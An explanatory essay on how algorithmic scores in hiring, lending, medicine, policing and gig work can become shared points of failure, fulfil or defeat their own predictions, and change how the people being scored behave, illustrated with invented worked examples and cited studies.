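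They propose choosing between models at random. Suppose that ten of 1,000 applicants are the best, and that one model selects all of them except Juan while another selects all except Alice. The models are equally good, so an employer loses nothing by picking one at random for each decision, and neither Alice nor Juan is rejected everywhere. If the number of jobs is fixed, someone else must do worse. Hedden and Raghavan object that candidates differ in merit, and that fairness may require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. This objection has less force for Alice and Juan, because no available model can reliably rank one above the other.

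### How a better ranking can produce worse hires

Employers may also lose by sharing a score. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm uses either its own recruiter's ranking or a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for both firms.

In this invented example, three candidates are worth 100, 20 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. A recruiter ranks them correctly 60% of the time, and the software does so 70% of the time. Otherwise, each ranks them in exactly the reverse order. The table gives the average value of each firm's hire.

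| | Firm 2 uses its recruiter | Firm 2 uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses its recruiter** | 47.2 each | Firm 1: 44.4; Firm 2: 54.4 |
| **Firm 1 uses the software** | Firm 1: 54.4; Firm 2: 44.4 | 45 each |

Each firm does better with the software, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, they average 45 instead of 47.2. The software is wrong 30% of the time, and both firms then miss the best candidate. Two recruiters working separately miss her only when both are wrong, which happens 16% of the time.

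Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the recruiters are, some shared algorithm will create this trap if the rankings meet two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each one's first choice must on average be better than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Not every shared algorithm will create the trap. In the example, software that was right more than about 74% of the time would leave both firms better off.

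Later work makes the danger look smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper limit on how much quality a related kind of hiring market can lose, and finds no serious risk to overall welfare. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) concludes that results can improve greatly if firms act strategically on the shared ranking instead of following it. Hedden and Raghavan add that a vendor could keep most of the benefit of separate opinions by combining many different algorithms into one, though they are unsure whether this is practical.

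### Is a shared score easier to put right?

Hedden and Raghavan's best argument for a shared score is that people can inspect it. If one algorithm ranks everybody, an unfair pattern can be traced to that algorithm, and a single correction reaches every employer. When thousands of managers decide separately, it is hard to tell where a pattern comes from. Kiviat's interviews support this, because no regulator could audit how each manager feels about foreclosures, and a manager who changed her mind would change the outcome only for her own applicants.

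In the pymetrics records, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants across all positions. The ratio of 0.90 is above 0.8, the level below which American regulators start to suspect discrimination, and the vendor's own earlier analysis had also found no problem. Bommasani and colleagues then looked at each position separately. Among positions with enough data, 10.6% had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and 30.7% of Black applicants had applied to at least one of these positions.

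The researchers could find this pattern because one company held four million decisions in the same format. They needed the company to share that data, and they fear that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same.

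## Can a score make its own prediction come true?

Computer scientists call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcomes or data it concerns. Such a prediction can fulfil itself, as when a low credit score leads to higher borrowing costs that push the borrower into default. It can also defeat itself, as when drivers avoid a road because an app forecasts a jam there.

### A wrong score that passes its check

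Suppose a lender has two groups of 1,000 borrowers. In both groups, 8% default if they pay 10% interest and 14% default if they pay 30%. The groups are equally risky, but the score wrongly puts group B's risk at 14%, so the lender charges group B more.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate at 10% interest | 8% | 8% |
| Default rate at 30% interest | 14% | 14% |
| Risk according to the score | 8% | 14% |
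| Interest the lender charges | 10% | 30% |
| Default rate the lender observes | 8% | 14% |

At the end of the year, the lender finds 80 defaults in group A and 140 in group B, exactly as the score predicted, so the score is calibrated. It also has some ranking power, with an AUC of 0.58. If everyone had paid 10%, the AUC would have been 0.5, no better than chance. The lender created the difference between the groups by charging them different prices, which caused 60 more people in group B to default.

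The lender won't discover the mistake from its profits either. Suppose each loan is $1,000 for a year and defaulters repay nothing. The lender earns 920 × $100 − 80 × $1,000 = $12,000 from group A and 860 × $300 − 140 × $1,000 = $118,000 from group B. A rival could profitably offer group B loans at 10%. But if the rival uses the same score, it expects 140 defaults and a loss of $54,000, so it doesn't offer them.

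It is hard to say whether this is an error harm. The score wrongly rated group B as riskier than group A, but 14% is the correct default rate for people who pay 30%. If the score had put group B at 8%, the lender would have charged 10%, and that prediction would also have come true. Both scores pass the accuracy check, so the check gives the lender no reason to prefer the 8% score, which would cause fewer defaults.

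### Why the lender's records don't reveal it

The lender has no record of anyone in group B paying 10% or anyone in group A paying 30%, so it cannot tell whether group B defaults more because of who its members are or because of what they pay. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that when a fixed rule turns people's data into predictions, records collected under that rule cannot, in general, separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the data behind it.

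A lender can test whether its prices cause some of the defaults it predicts by offering a different rate to borrowers chosen at random. If it offered 10% interest to 500 randomly chosen members of group B, about 40 would default instead of the 70 that the score implies. It can also compare people just above and just below the boundary between two price tiers. They are nearly alike but pay different prices, so if defaults jump at the boundary, the price is probably the cause. Both methods require the lender to store each prediction alongside the outcome. The lender could also find the mistake in old records from a time when everyone paid 10%, but a lender that has long used scores to set prices may not have any.

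*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a lender could predict each person's risk at each interest rate. That would remove the confusion in the example, but only if the lender had already charged similar people different rates.

A lender learns even less from refusing people than from overcharging them. The lender with the toy scorecard refuses everyone below 120 points, so it never learns which of them would have repaid. If it underestimates an applicant's risk and lends to her, it may see her default and correct the score, but if it overestimates her risk and refuses her, it gets no evidence of the mistake, which can then last indefinitely. The next model then learns only from the loans that the lender approved, as Fybish and Susnjak (2025) point out in *When Predictions Shape Reality*.

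Doctors can face the same problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. If a model puts patients who have had a stem-cell transplant below 10%, they never get the machine, and their survival may worsen. If ECMO later improved enough to save some of them, the hospital would have no way of noticing. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that such a forecast hinders learning even when the patient would have died with treatment, because doctors cannot tell from the death whether the forecast was right.

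### Does retraining correct the score?

Lenders update their scores with new data, which might eventually remove the mistake. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when it does. They write *θ* for a model's settings, such as the points on a scorecard, and D(*θ*) for the distribution of data that results from using the model to make decisions. In the loan example, D(*θ*) includes the 140 defaults in group B. Standard machine learning assumes the distribution is the same whichever model is in use.

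Let ℓ(*z*; *θ*) be the model's error on a person's record *z*. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data that its own use brings about:

PR(*θ*) = average of ℓ(*z*; *θ*) over records *z* drawn from D(*θ*).

A model *θ*\* is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average error on the data that *θ*\* brings about:

*θ*\* = the *θ* that minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; *θ*) over records *z* drawn from D(*θ*\*).

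Retraining a stable model on new data gives the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

The sensitivity *ε* limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. *γ* measures how sharply the error curves upwards as the model moves away from its best setting, and *β* limits how much the slope of the error can change when the model or the data change. Retraining converges on a stable model if people's outcomes respond weakly enough to the model. In that case, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*.

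Suppose a model predicts one number, such as a group's default rate, and the error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Then *γ* and *β* are both 2, so the condition is that *ε* must be less than 1, meaning that raising the predicted risk by one percentage point must raise the actual default rate by less than one point.

Suppose the lender raises its price smoothly with the predicted risk, so that the default rate is 6% plus a quarter of the predicted rate. If the lender wrongly predicts 14% at first, it observes a default rate of 6% + 3.5% = 9.5%. When it updates its prediction to 9.5%, it observes 8.4%. The next update gives 8.1%, and later ones move the rate closer to 8%, so the initial mistake disappears within a few rounds.

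But if the lender charges 10% interest when the predicted risk is below 10% and 30% when it is above, the mistake can last forever. The condition fails because a tiny change in the prediction, from 9.9% to 10.1%, raises the default rate from 8% to 14%. Both 8% and 14% are now stable predictions for group B, so a lender that starts by predicting 14% will keep predicting it however often it retrains.

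A stable model can still be a poor one. In this example the average squared error for group B is 0.12 at the 14% prediction and 0.07 at the 8% prediction, so the lender stays with the worse model even by its own measure. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models are close to the best one when *ε* is small and the error function is well behaved. However, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

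A lender can minimise performative risk without borrowers doing well. It could charge a group so much that everyone defaulted, predict a 100% default rate and have no error. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes between predicting well by learning how people behave and predicting well by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

Several papers from 2026 extend this theory, using only mathematics and tests on wholly or partly simulated data. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study when a lender can give prediction ranges that are guaranteed to be right a set share of the time. In their lending model, the feedback is stronger when getting a loan has a bigger effect on repayment and when more applicants are close to the cut-off. Beyond a critical strength of feedback, no method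 can guarantee useful ranges in every case. At half that strength, the lender needs about four times as much data as it would without feedback, and at 90% it needs about 100 times as much. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, find that the usual confidence ranges can be much too narrow even after repeated retraining, because errors in one round affect the data for the next.

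### How much does a loan's price affect default?

The loan example assumes that 20 extra percentage points of interest raise the default rate by 6 points. Field experiments have found much smaller effects.

The largest study, *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025), covered 144,000 holders of a Mexican credit card aimed at people with little or no credit history. For 26 months, the bank charged them randomly chosen interest rates of 15%, 25%, 35% or 45%. Cutting the rate from 45% to 15% lowered default by 2.5 percentage points, compared with an overall default rate of 19%. Regulators at Mexico's central bank had predicted a fall of 8.6 points. The cut had no effect on the newest borrowers, who were the most likely to default. Losing a job had about seven times as much effect on default as the interest rate did.

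The Mexican cut reduced the interest rate by two-thirds and default by about 13%. Going from 30% to 10% in the loan example is also a cut of two-thirds, so if it had the same proportional effect, group B would default at about 9.2% when paying 30%, instead of 14%. The lender would notice that its score overestimated default, and retraining would remove most of the error.

Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, also found that a lower interest rate had little effect on whether people repaid. A South African lender, which typically charged about 200% a year, gave some customers a lower rate than it had advertised, and told them only after they had applied. Most of the estimated effects on repayment were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The lender also promised some borrowers the same low rate on future loans if they repaid on time, and this reduced default by 13%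 to 21%. So the prospect of cheap credit seems to motivate people to repay. Somebody with a low score may be less motivated, because she does not expect good terms anyway.

A low score may also do more damage than a high price on one loan, because many lenders see it at once. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, measured the effect of the score itself. A lender's check of an applicant's file can lower her score, but the scoring rule counts several checks within 14 days as one. People whose checks fall just outside the 14 days therefore get lower scores than people with otherwise similar credit reports whose checks fall just inside. An extra counted check lowered scores by five points on average. It raised default over two years by 3.2 percentage points among people with earlier bad marks on their files, but had no effect on people with clean records. Duarte and Fonseca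 estimate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling for people with bad marks.

An earlier study by Purnanandam and Wirth, whose abstract appears in Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate*, found a much larger effect. It used a regulatory change in March 2020 that gave some borrowers on an online lending marketplace higher scores than others with similar risk. A FICO score one standard deviation higher reduced their default rate by 76% over the following year. That score difference is far bigger than five points, and the pandemic year may not have been typical.

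Duarte and Fonseca add that the people who design scores may not want to prevent these defaults. Designers who aim to separate defaulters from repayers benefit from the defaults that the score causes, though they would want fewer if they aimed for accurate forecasts. In the loan example, overcharging group B raised the score's AUC, which measures this separation, from 0.5 to 0.58, but it also raised the score's average squared error for the group from 0.07 to 0.12.

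### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that ranking power can rise because a model is doing harm. Their main example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients with a good chance of surviving six months. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, and the hospital stops treating them. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients who would have benefited most.

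Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with radiotherapy and 25% without. If the two groups are the same size, the model's AUC is 0.60 while everyone gets radiotherapy. When the hospital starts using the model to withhold radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, 15 more of every 100 of them die within six months, and these deaths raise the AUC to 0.68.

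A calibration check would reveal the problem here, since the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which 25% now survive. But once the hospital retrains the model, the new version will predict 25% and look calibrated again. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed any group's outcomes, so a useful model should lose its calibration. If it stays calibrated, either the doctors treated people as before or the change in treatment made no difference.

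These results come from mathematics and simulation, not from patients' records. The proofs assume that the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic and that the hospital previously treated everybody or nobody. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing a model by giving it to randomly chosen doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

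A good forecast can also look bad because people acted on it. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital that predicts which patients are likely to be readmitted and gives them extra care. If the care works, the patients stay at home and the forecast turns out wrong. A school's warning that a pupil may drop out can turn out wrong for the same reason.

Suppose patients whom the model flags have a 20% risk of readmission, against 10% for everyone else, and follow-up visits cut the flagged patients' risk to 10%. The model then has an AUC of 0.5, which means it ranks patients no better than chance. A hospital that judged it by its AUC would scrap it and end the visits, and the flagged patients' risk would go back up to 20%.

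Retraining can cause the same problem. If the hospital offers visits to anyone with a predicted risk above 15%, the new data show a 10% risk, so the retrained model stops flagging these patients and the visits end. Their risk then returns to 20%, and the next model flags them again. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which the model switches back and forth forever because no stable model exists. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that this can happen whenever decisions depend on a cut-off. The hospital would do better to predict the risk that patients would face without the visits.

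### When people stop investing in skills

A low prediction can also come true by discouraging people from acquiring the skills that would prove it wrong. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) model employers who cannot observe directly whether an applicant is qualified. Employers rely on a test result, the applicant's group, and their belief about how many people in that group are qualified. Workers decide whether to pay for training before they apply.

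Suppose a third of trained applicants pass the test clearly and the rest get an unclear result. Of untrained applicants, a third get an unclear result and the rest fail. The job is worth $9,000 more to a worker than the alternative. Employers hire everyone who passes clearly, and they hire someone with an unclear result only if that person is more likely than not to be trained.

If employers believe that 70% of group A are trained, they calculate that 82% of its members with unclear results are trained, so they hire them. Training then raises a worker's chance of getting the job from one in three to certainty, which is worth $6,000. If employers believe that only 30% of group B are trained, they calculate that 46% of its members with unclear results are trained, so they reject them. Training then raises a worker's chance from zero to one in three, which is worth $3,000. If 70% of people in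 each group can train for less than $6,000 and 30% for less than $3,000, then 70% of group A and 30% of group B will train, as employers believed, even though the groups started out identical.

Neither side can easily escape this situation, because one woman in group B who trains does not change what employers believe about her group, and an employer who hires group B's unclear cases will find that most of them are untrained. Coate and Loury show that a hiring quota may help by making training worthwhile, but it may backfire if employers fill it by lowering their standards so far that group B's members can get the job without training. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) find in another theoretical model that an institution can get two groups to behave alike by changing what is at stake for them. It may then have to attach different consequences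 to the same decision for each group.

### When police records reflect earlier searches

Harcourt (2007) argues in *Against Prediction* that police profiling can distort the data that later seem to justify it, which he calls a ratchet effect. Suppose police search 1,000 drivers a year, at first half from each of two equally large groups, and that 6% of drivers in group A and 8% in group B carry something illegal. In the first year the police find 30 offenders in group A and 40 in group B, so group B accounts for 57% of the offenders they find. If they then divide each year's searches in proportion to the offenders found the year before, group B accounts for 64% of the offenders found in the second year, 70% in the third and 76% in the fourth, although its share of all offenders is still 57%.

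The police could avoid this mistake by dividing the number of offenders found by the number of searches, which would give 6% and 8% every year. That requires a record of every search, including those that found nothing. Someone who forecasts crime from arrest or prison records alone cannot make this correction.

Harcourt also argues that profiling may increase total crime, even if the police are right about which group offends more. Searching group B more often should deter some of its members, but group A's members now face fewer searches and may offend more. Suppose each group has 10,000 drivers, and profiling lowers offending in group B from 8% to 7.5% and raises it in group A from 6% to 7%. Group B then has 50 fewer offenders and group A has 100 more, so the total rises from 1,400 to 1,450.

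The result depends on which group responds more to the risk of a search. If group B responded more, profiling would reduce crime. Harcourt thinks the profiled group may well respond less, for instance because its members have fewer legal ways to earn money. Arrest records cannot show which group responds more, because they leave out the offenders in group A whom the police no longer search.

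## How do people change when they know they are scored?

An expensive loan can push a borrower into default even if she has never heard of her score. People may also change their behaviour because they know they are being scored, which social scientists call reactivity. Some of this is cheating, but much of it is honest, as when a borrower starts paying her bills on time or a job applicant describes herself differently.

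### A magazine's ranking of law schools

The best-known study of reactivity, *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), is about organisations. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed deans, professors and staff at American law schools about the yearly ranking in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. The magazine based 40% of a school's position on its reputation among academics, lawyers and judges, 25% on how selective its admissions were, 20% on how many graduates found work, and 15% on resources such as spending per student.

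Schools moved money towards whatever counted towards their scores. They offered more scholarships to applicants with high admission-test scores, which left less for applicants in financial need. They printed brochures for the academics at other schools who would fill in the reputation survey. Careers staff spent time tracking down graduates to ask whether they had jobs, when they could have been helping students find work. Admissions officers grew warier of admitting promising applicants with low test scores.

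Espeland and Sauder trace these changes partly to commensuration, their term for turning different qualities into amounts of one thing. For example, one law school may train lawyers for poor rural counties and another for Wall Street firms. Ranking the schools turns that difference into a gap of, say, forty places, which the dean of the lower-ranked school has to explain.

The ranking is also self-fulfilling, much as a credit score can be. Suppose two schools are equally good, but chance differences in the survey put one at 24th and the other at 27th. Some strong applicants choose the 24th-placed school because of its rank, which raises its average test score. Being more selective then helps it in the next ranking. Sauder and Lancaster (2006) studied law school admissions in *Do Rankings Matter?* and concluded that the rankings help to create differences between schools by magnifying small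 and statistically random ones.

Interviews are weaker evidence than admissions data, since a dean may find it convenient to blame a magazine for an unpopular decision. Applicants also benefited from the rankings, because they had few other ways to compare schools. But some schools eventually decided that the pressure was real enough to act on, and in November 2022 the law schools of Yale and Harvard stopped supplying data to the magazine, which kept ranking them and changed its formula.

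### Ways to be a person

Classifications can change how people see themselves as well as what they do. The philosopher Ian Hacking's main example, in *Making Up People* (2006), is multiple personality. Around 1970, a few American psychiatrists began to diagnose it, and unhappy people started to show the symptoms their doctors expected. At first a patient had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and having many had become part of the standard description, so therapists tried to draw out more. Hacking calls this a looping effect, in which the classification changes people and the changed people then alter the classification.

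Ian Hacking argues that in 1955 multiple personality was not "a way to be a person", with its own meeting places, experts and story about its causes. He separates this from the claim that there were no multiple personalities in 1955, which his argument does not need. He thinks believers in the diagnosis and sceptics can both accept the first claim, and he does not say that psychiatrists invented the distress. He draws the same distinction for autistic adults who speak fluently. Such people existed before 1950, but they did not think of themselves as a kind of person or deal with employers and doctors as members of one.

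Hacking lists counting, measuring and setting norms among the activities that make up new kinds of people. The World Health Organization's decision in 1998 to call anyone with a body mass index above 25 overweight gave many people a new description of themselves. A credit score does something similar if a person comes to think of herself as a bad risk, like the laundromat owner who said he would not lend himself money. But a score may have much less effect than the classifications Hacking describes, which involved clinics, therapists and years of treatment. He also mentions a rival view that the treatments change people and the ideas do not. A borrower with a low score gets both a label and a higher price for credit, and Hacking's historical cases cannot show which of them changes her.

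People also interpret the same kind of score differently. Bellesia and colleagues (2023) interviewed skilled freelancers on a large online platform for *Algorithms and their Affordances*. Some saw their score as a barrier, some as a way of being seen, some as the rules of the game and some as an extension of themselves. Their feelings and behaviour differed accordingly.

### What applicants tell an AI about themselves

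If people's reactions depend on what they think a score rewards, they may react to a scoring rule that doesn't exist. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, tested this in twelve studies with 13,342 participants. They expected people to believe that an AI values analytical thinking over intuition and emotion, and so to describe themselves as more analytical.

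The researchers told some people, in a single sentence, that an AI would assess them and told others that a person would, then asked how they approach tasks. In the pilot study, they advertised two versions of a real event-planning job on the freelance site Upwork, which differed only in who would assess the applications. In another study, participants imagined applying to a fictitious college. In a later one, the answers actually helped decide who could join a paid research pool. Participants in that study ranked eight descriptions of themselves, four analytical and four intuitive. The positions of the four analytical descriptions add up to between 10, if they all come first, and 26, if they all come last.

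| Study | People | Measure | Human assessor | AI assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork job | 278 | Analytical, 1 to 7 | 4.02 | 4.41 |
| Imagined college | 513 | Analytical, 1 to 7 | 5.59 | 6.00 |
| Imagined college | 513 | Intuitive, 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 4.20 |
| Research pool | 1,789 | Position total (lower is more analytical) | 18 | 16 |

The effects on the analytical ratings are small to moderate, at 0.25 standard deviations for the Upwork job and 0.44 for the college. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person facing the AI would give a more analytical self-description than a randomly chosen person facing a human about 57% of the time for the job and 62% for the college. With no effect, it would be 50%.

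Another study, of 1,138 people, included a group who described themselves without expecting to be assessed. They averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for people facing a human assessor and 5.85 for people facing an AI assessor. So people also described themselves as more analytical for a human, but the increase for an AI was more than twice as large.

The researchers also tested whether the belief caused the effect by trying to change it. When they asked people to write down why an algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected, the effect disappeared. When they told people it was a mistake to think an algorithm could not deal with emotion and intuition, participants described themselves as slightly less analytical than those assessed by a human. Telling candidates that an AI handles the first stages but a human makes the final decision, as some employers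 do, reduced the effect but did not remove it.

Participants often faced a human assessor on one occasion and an AI on the other, so Goergen and colleagues could compare who would be selected under each. If an employer wanted candidates above 6 on the analytical scale, 27% of participants would be selected only under AI assessment. This cut-off was hypothetical, although the researchers found similar patterns at others. It was also close to the average answer, so a small shift in answers would move many people across it. Those who switched assessor rated themselves 0.48 points higher on average under the AI, but the reported effect size implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Some of the 27% would probably have crossed the cut-off even with the same assessor, because people's answers vary from one occasion to the next.

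If an employer takes the highest scorers, the change affects who is chosen only when some applicants raise their ratings more than others. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe would rate themselves 6.5, 5.5 and 5.0 on being analytical for a human assessor, and 6.7, 5.8 and 6.4 for an AI. An employer with two places would take Ana and Ben if a human assessed them, but Ana and Chloe if an AI did, because Chloe believed more strongly that the AI favoured analytical people. In the studies, the effect was larger among younger people and was not detectable above the age of about 62. An employer that rewarded analytical self-descriptions would therefore favour younger applicants because they adjusted their answers more to suit the AI.

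Nearly all the participants came from an online research panel, and the Upwork pilot could not guarantee random assignment. The researchers measured what people wrote about themselves, not how they later worked. The averages also do not show that candidates became more alike, the change that would worry an employer most. Goergen and colleagues wrote only that candidates present a "potentially more homogeneous" version of themselves, in *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (Harvard Business Review, 2025). If everyone answers a question the same way, the employer learns nothing from it. An event planner who hides her feel for people also loses the chance to be chosen for it.

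### Showing borrowers their score

Knowing they are scored may improve people's behaviour when the actions that raise the score also benefit them. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, ran a field experiment with more than 400,000 Americans who had student loans. They messaged a randomly chosen group to tell them they could look up their FICO score. That group made fewer late payments, and its scores rose. In a survey, people who got the messages were less likely to overestimate their score, so some had probably thought their credit was better than it was.

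The average effects were small, and with so many borrowers even a tiny change is statistically significant. But a message costs almost nothing to send, and it can only affect borrowers who go on to look at their score. Borrowers also did not have to fake anything to respond. Paying on time avoids a late fee whether or not the credit bureau records the payment or the score predicts anything.

Other messages to borrowers have had more mixed results. In a second American experiment, *Nudging credit scores in the field*, researchers sent people text reminders about their credit. People with middling scores paid more reliably, but their scores did not change, perhaps because good payments take longer to show up than bad ones. The reminders lowered the scores of people who started with high ones, because more of their debts went to collection agencies. The experiment does not explain why this happened,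 but one guess is that some of them took the message as a sign that they could be less careful.

The toy scorecard shows how the same advice can help one person and hurt another, however accurate the scorecard is. The applicant with 100 points uses 70% of her credit limit. If she gets below 50%, she gains 20 points and reaches the lender's cut-off of 120. If she does this with spare savings, she also stops paying interest on the amount she repays, so she is better off even if the lender turns her down. If she finds the money by putting off a dentist's appointment, she may be worse off even if she gets the loan.

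Fear of a lower score can also stop people from doing sensible things. A borrower who has heard that every application lowers her score may accept the first lender's $200 charge without finding out that another would have charged $150. The rule that counts several credit checks within 14 days as one can reassure her only if she knows about it. She may also keep paying an annual fee on an old card because she fears that closing it would shorten her credit history.

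### What rated workers do and avoid

Workers on online platforms can get a rating after every job, and the rating helps decide whether they get another job. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) reports a survey of almost 4,000 online platform workers in 15 EU countries. More than 70% worked under points or ratings, and between 20% and 27% used platforms that immediately suspend or remove people whose work falls below a threshold. In Britain, about two-thirds of delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers in a survey led by the University of Cambridge feared unfair feedback, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Riders and drivers in the UK gig economy suffer anxiety over ratings* (2025).

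Rahman and Cameron spent several years as workers and customers on a freelancing platform and a ride-hailing platform. They found, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Gig Workers Push Back Against Their “Digital Boss”* (2022), that drivers cancelled trips when a passenger's manner suggested a low rating, and that some freelancers abandoned jobs halfway, without pay, to avoid a bad review. Passengers who seem difficult may therefore wait longer for a car. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that workers on crowdsourcing sites, who do small online tasks for researchers and firms, said they might avoid studies with several sessions because a rejection partway through could lower their completion rate. Other workers may avoid complaining. One person interviewed for *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of Indian gig work, said that some platforms had deactivated workers who raised concerns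 or joined protests.

The strain can reduce the quality that the rating is supposed to protect. Rice University's *Hidden costs of gig work* describes research in which gig workers who received negative ratings found it harder to switch off and performed worse the next day, especially if they feared losing access to work. But *The double-edged sword effect of algorithmic management on work engagement* (2025) found that food-delivery riders who saw algorithmic management as a challenge were more engaged in their work, while those who saw it as a threat were less engaged. Bellesia and colleagues found a similar pattern among freelancers.

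*Who Gets Blamed for the Blackout?* (Hasan and Hasan, 2026) analyses interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers who sell design, programming and marketing on sites such as Fiverr and Upwork. Fiverr shows clients how quickly a freelancer usually replies, and Upwork warns that people whose success score falls below 79% may struggle to reach new clients. Ten of the 30 had taken low-paid work to keep their profiles active or earn ratings. Some worked through the night to suit clients in other time zones. Six described buying battery units so that power cuts would not interrupt a conversation, and five described buying a second internet connection or mobile data.

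They had reason to worry, since 21 of 65 interruptions, such as power cuts, internet failures and illness, led to a lasting loss. This was usually because clients who could not see the cause took the worker's silence for unreliability. When the government shut down the internet in July 2024, one web designer lost five clients and kept the two who had seen the news on the BBC. The sample is small, and the interviewers did not ask specifically how outages affected ratings. Some interviewees also lost rank without learning why, so the platforms may have played a larger part in these losses than it appears.

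Better information would remove some of this burden. If a platform reliably excused power cuts, fewer freelancers would need to buy batteries. But better information would not help a designer who stays up until three in the morning to answer an American client within minutes. The site already records her response time correctly, and measuring it more exactly would give her more reason to stay awake.

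## What happens when people game a score?

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to help choose its pupils. Parents who heard about this could fill an attic with unread books. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce gaming, which means raising a score without changing the quality the score is meant to measure. The parents wouldn't be lying or breaking a rule, but the number of books would become a worse guide to how their child will do.

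### A game between a lender and its applicants

Hardt and colleagues treat scoring as a game in which the scorer moves first. It publishes a rule *f*, which turns a person's data into a decision. Each person starts with data *x*, sees the rule, and can change the data to *x*′ at a cost *c*(*x*, *x*′). She chooses

*x*′ = the data that maximises *f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′),

where *f*(*x*′) is what the resulting decision is worth to her. If the scorer would accept her anyway, or if no change is worth its cost, she leaves her data alone. The scorer expects all this and picks the rule that will produce the most correct decisions after everyone has responded. A decision counts as correct if it suits the person's original data.

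In this invented example, a loan is worth 100 to every applicant, and raising a score by one point costs 5. The lender wants to lend to people whose score would be at least 620 without any gaming. If it publishes a cut-off of 620, an applicant will pay for up to 100 / 5 = 20 extra points. Everyone from 600 up therefore gets a loan, including people between 600 and 619 whom the lender wanted to refuse. (Someone at exactly 600 only breaks even, but assume she goes ahead.)

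The lender responds by raising the cut-off to 640. Only people who started at 620 or more can now afford to reach it, so the lender's decisions are correct again. But applicants who started between 620 and 639 now have to pay to raise their scores, even though they were already creditworthy. Someone who starts at 620 spends 100 to get a loan worth 100. The last column of the table shows the results for people who pay 10 per point.

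| Score without gaming | Cut-off 620, points cost 5 | Cut-off 640, points cost 5 | Cut-off 640, points cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | pays 100, gets loan | refused | refused |
| 610 | pays 50, gets loan | refused | refused |
| 620 | pays nothing, gets loan | pays 100, gets loan | refused |
| 630 | pays nothing, gets loan | pays 50, gets loan | pays 100, gets loan |
| 640 | pays nothing, gets loan | pays nothing, gets loan | pays nothing, gets loan |

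Finding the best rule is easy here because the data are a single number. Hardt and colleagues prove that it stays manageable with more complicated data if each state takes a fixed total effort to reach, whatever the route. Someone with 50 books who wants 100, for instance, pays for 50 more. For arbitrary patterns of effort, nobody knows a fast method that reliably gets close to the best rule. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that it can be hard to find even a locally best rule, one that no small change would improve. Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when they had misjudged how much effort gaming took the spammers and there was only a little gaming.

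### Who pays for the higher cut-off

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure what happens to the honest applicants. They define the social burden of a rule as the average cost that qualified people would have to pay to be accepted:

social burden = average, over qualified people, of the lowest *c*(*x*, *x*′) that gets them accepted.

Suppose equal numbers of qualified applicants start at 620, 630 and 640, and each extra point costs 5. The burden is 0 at a cut-off of 620, about 17 at 630 and 50 at 640. Milli and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If reaching a better record always costs more the further a person has to go, any rule that is more accurate for the lender than the cut-off it would use if nobody gamed also increases the burden on qualified people.

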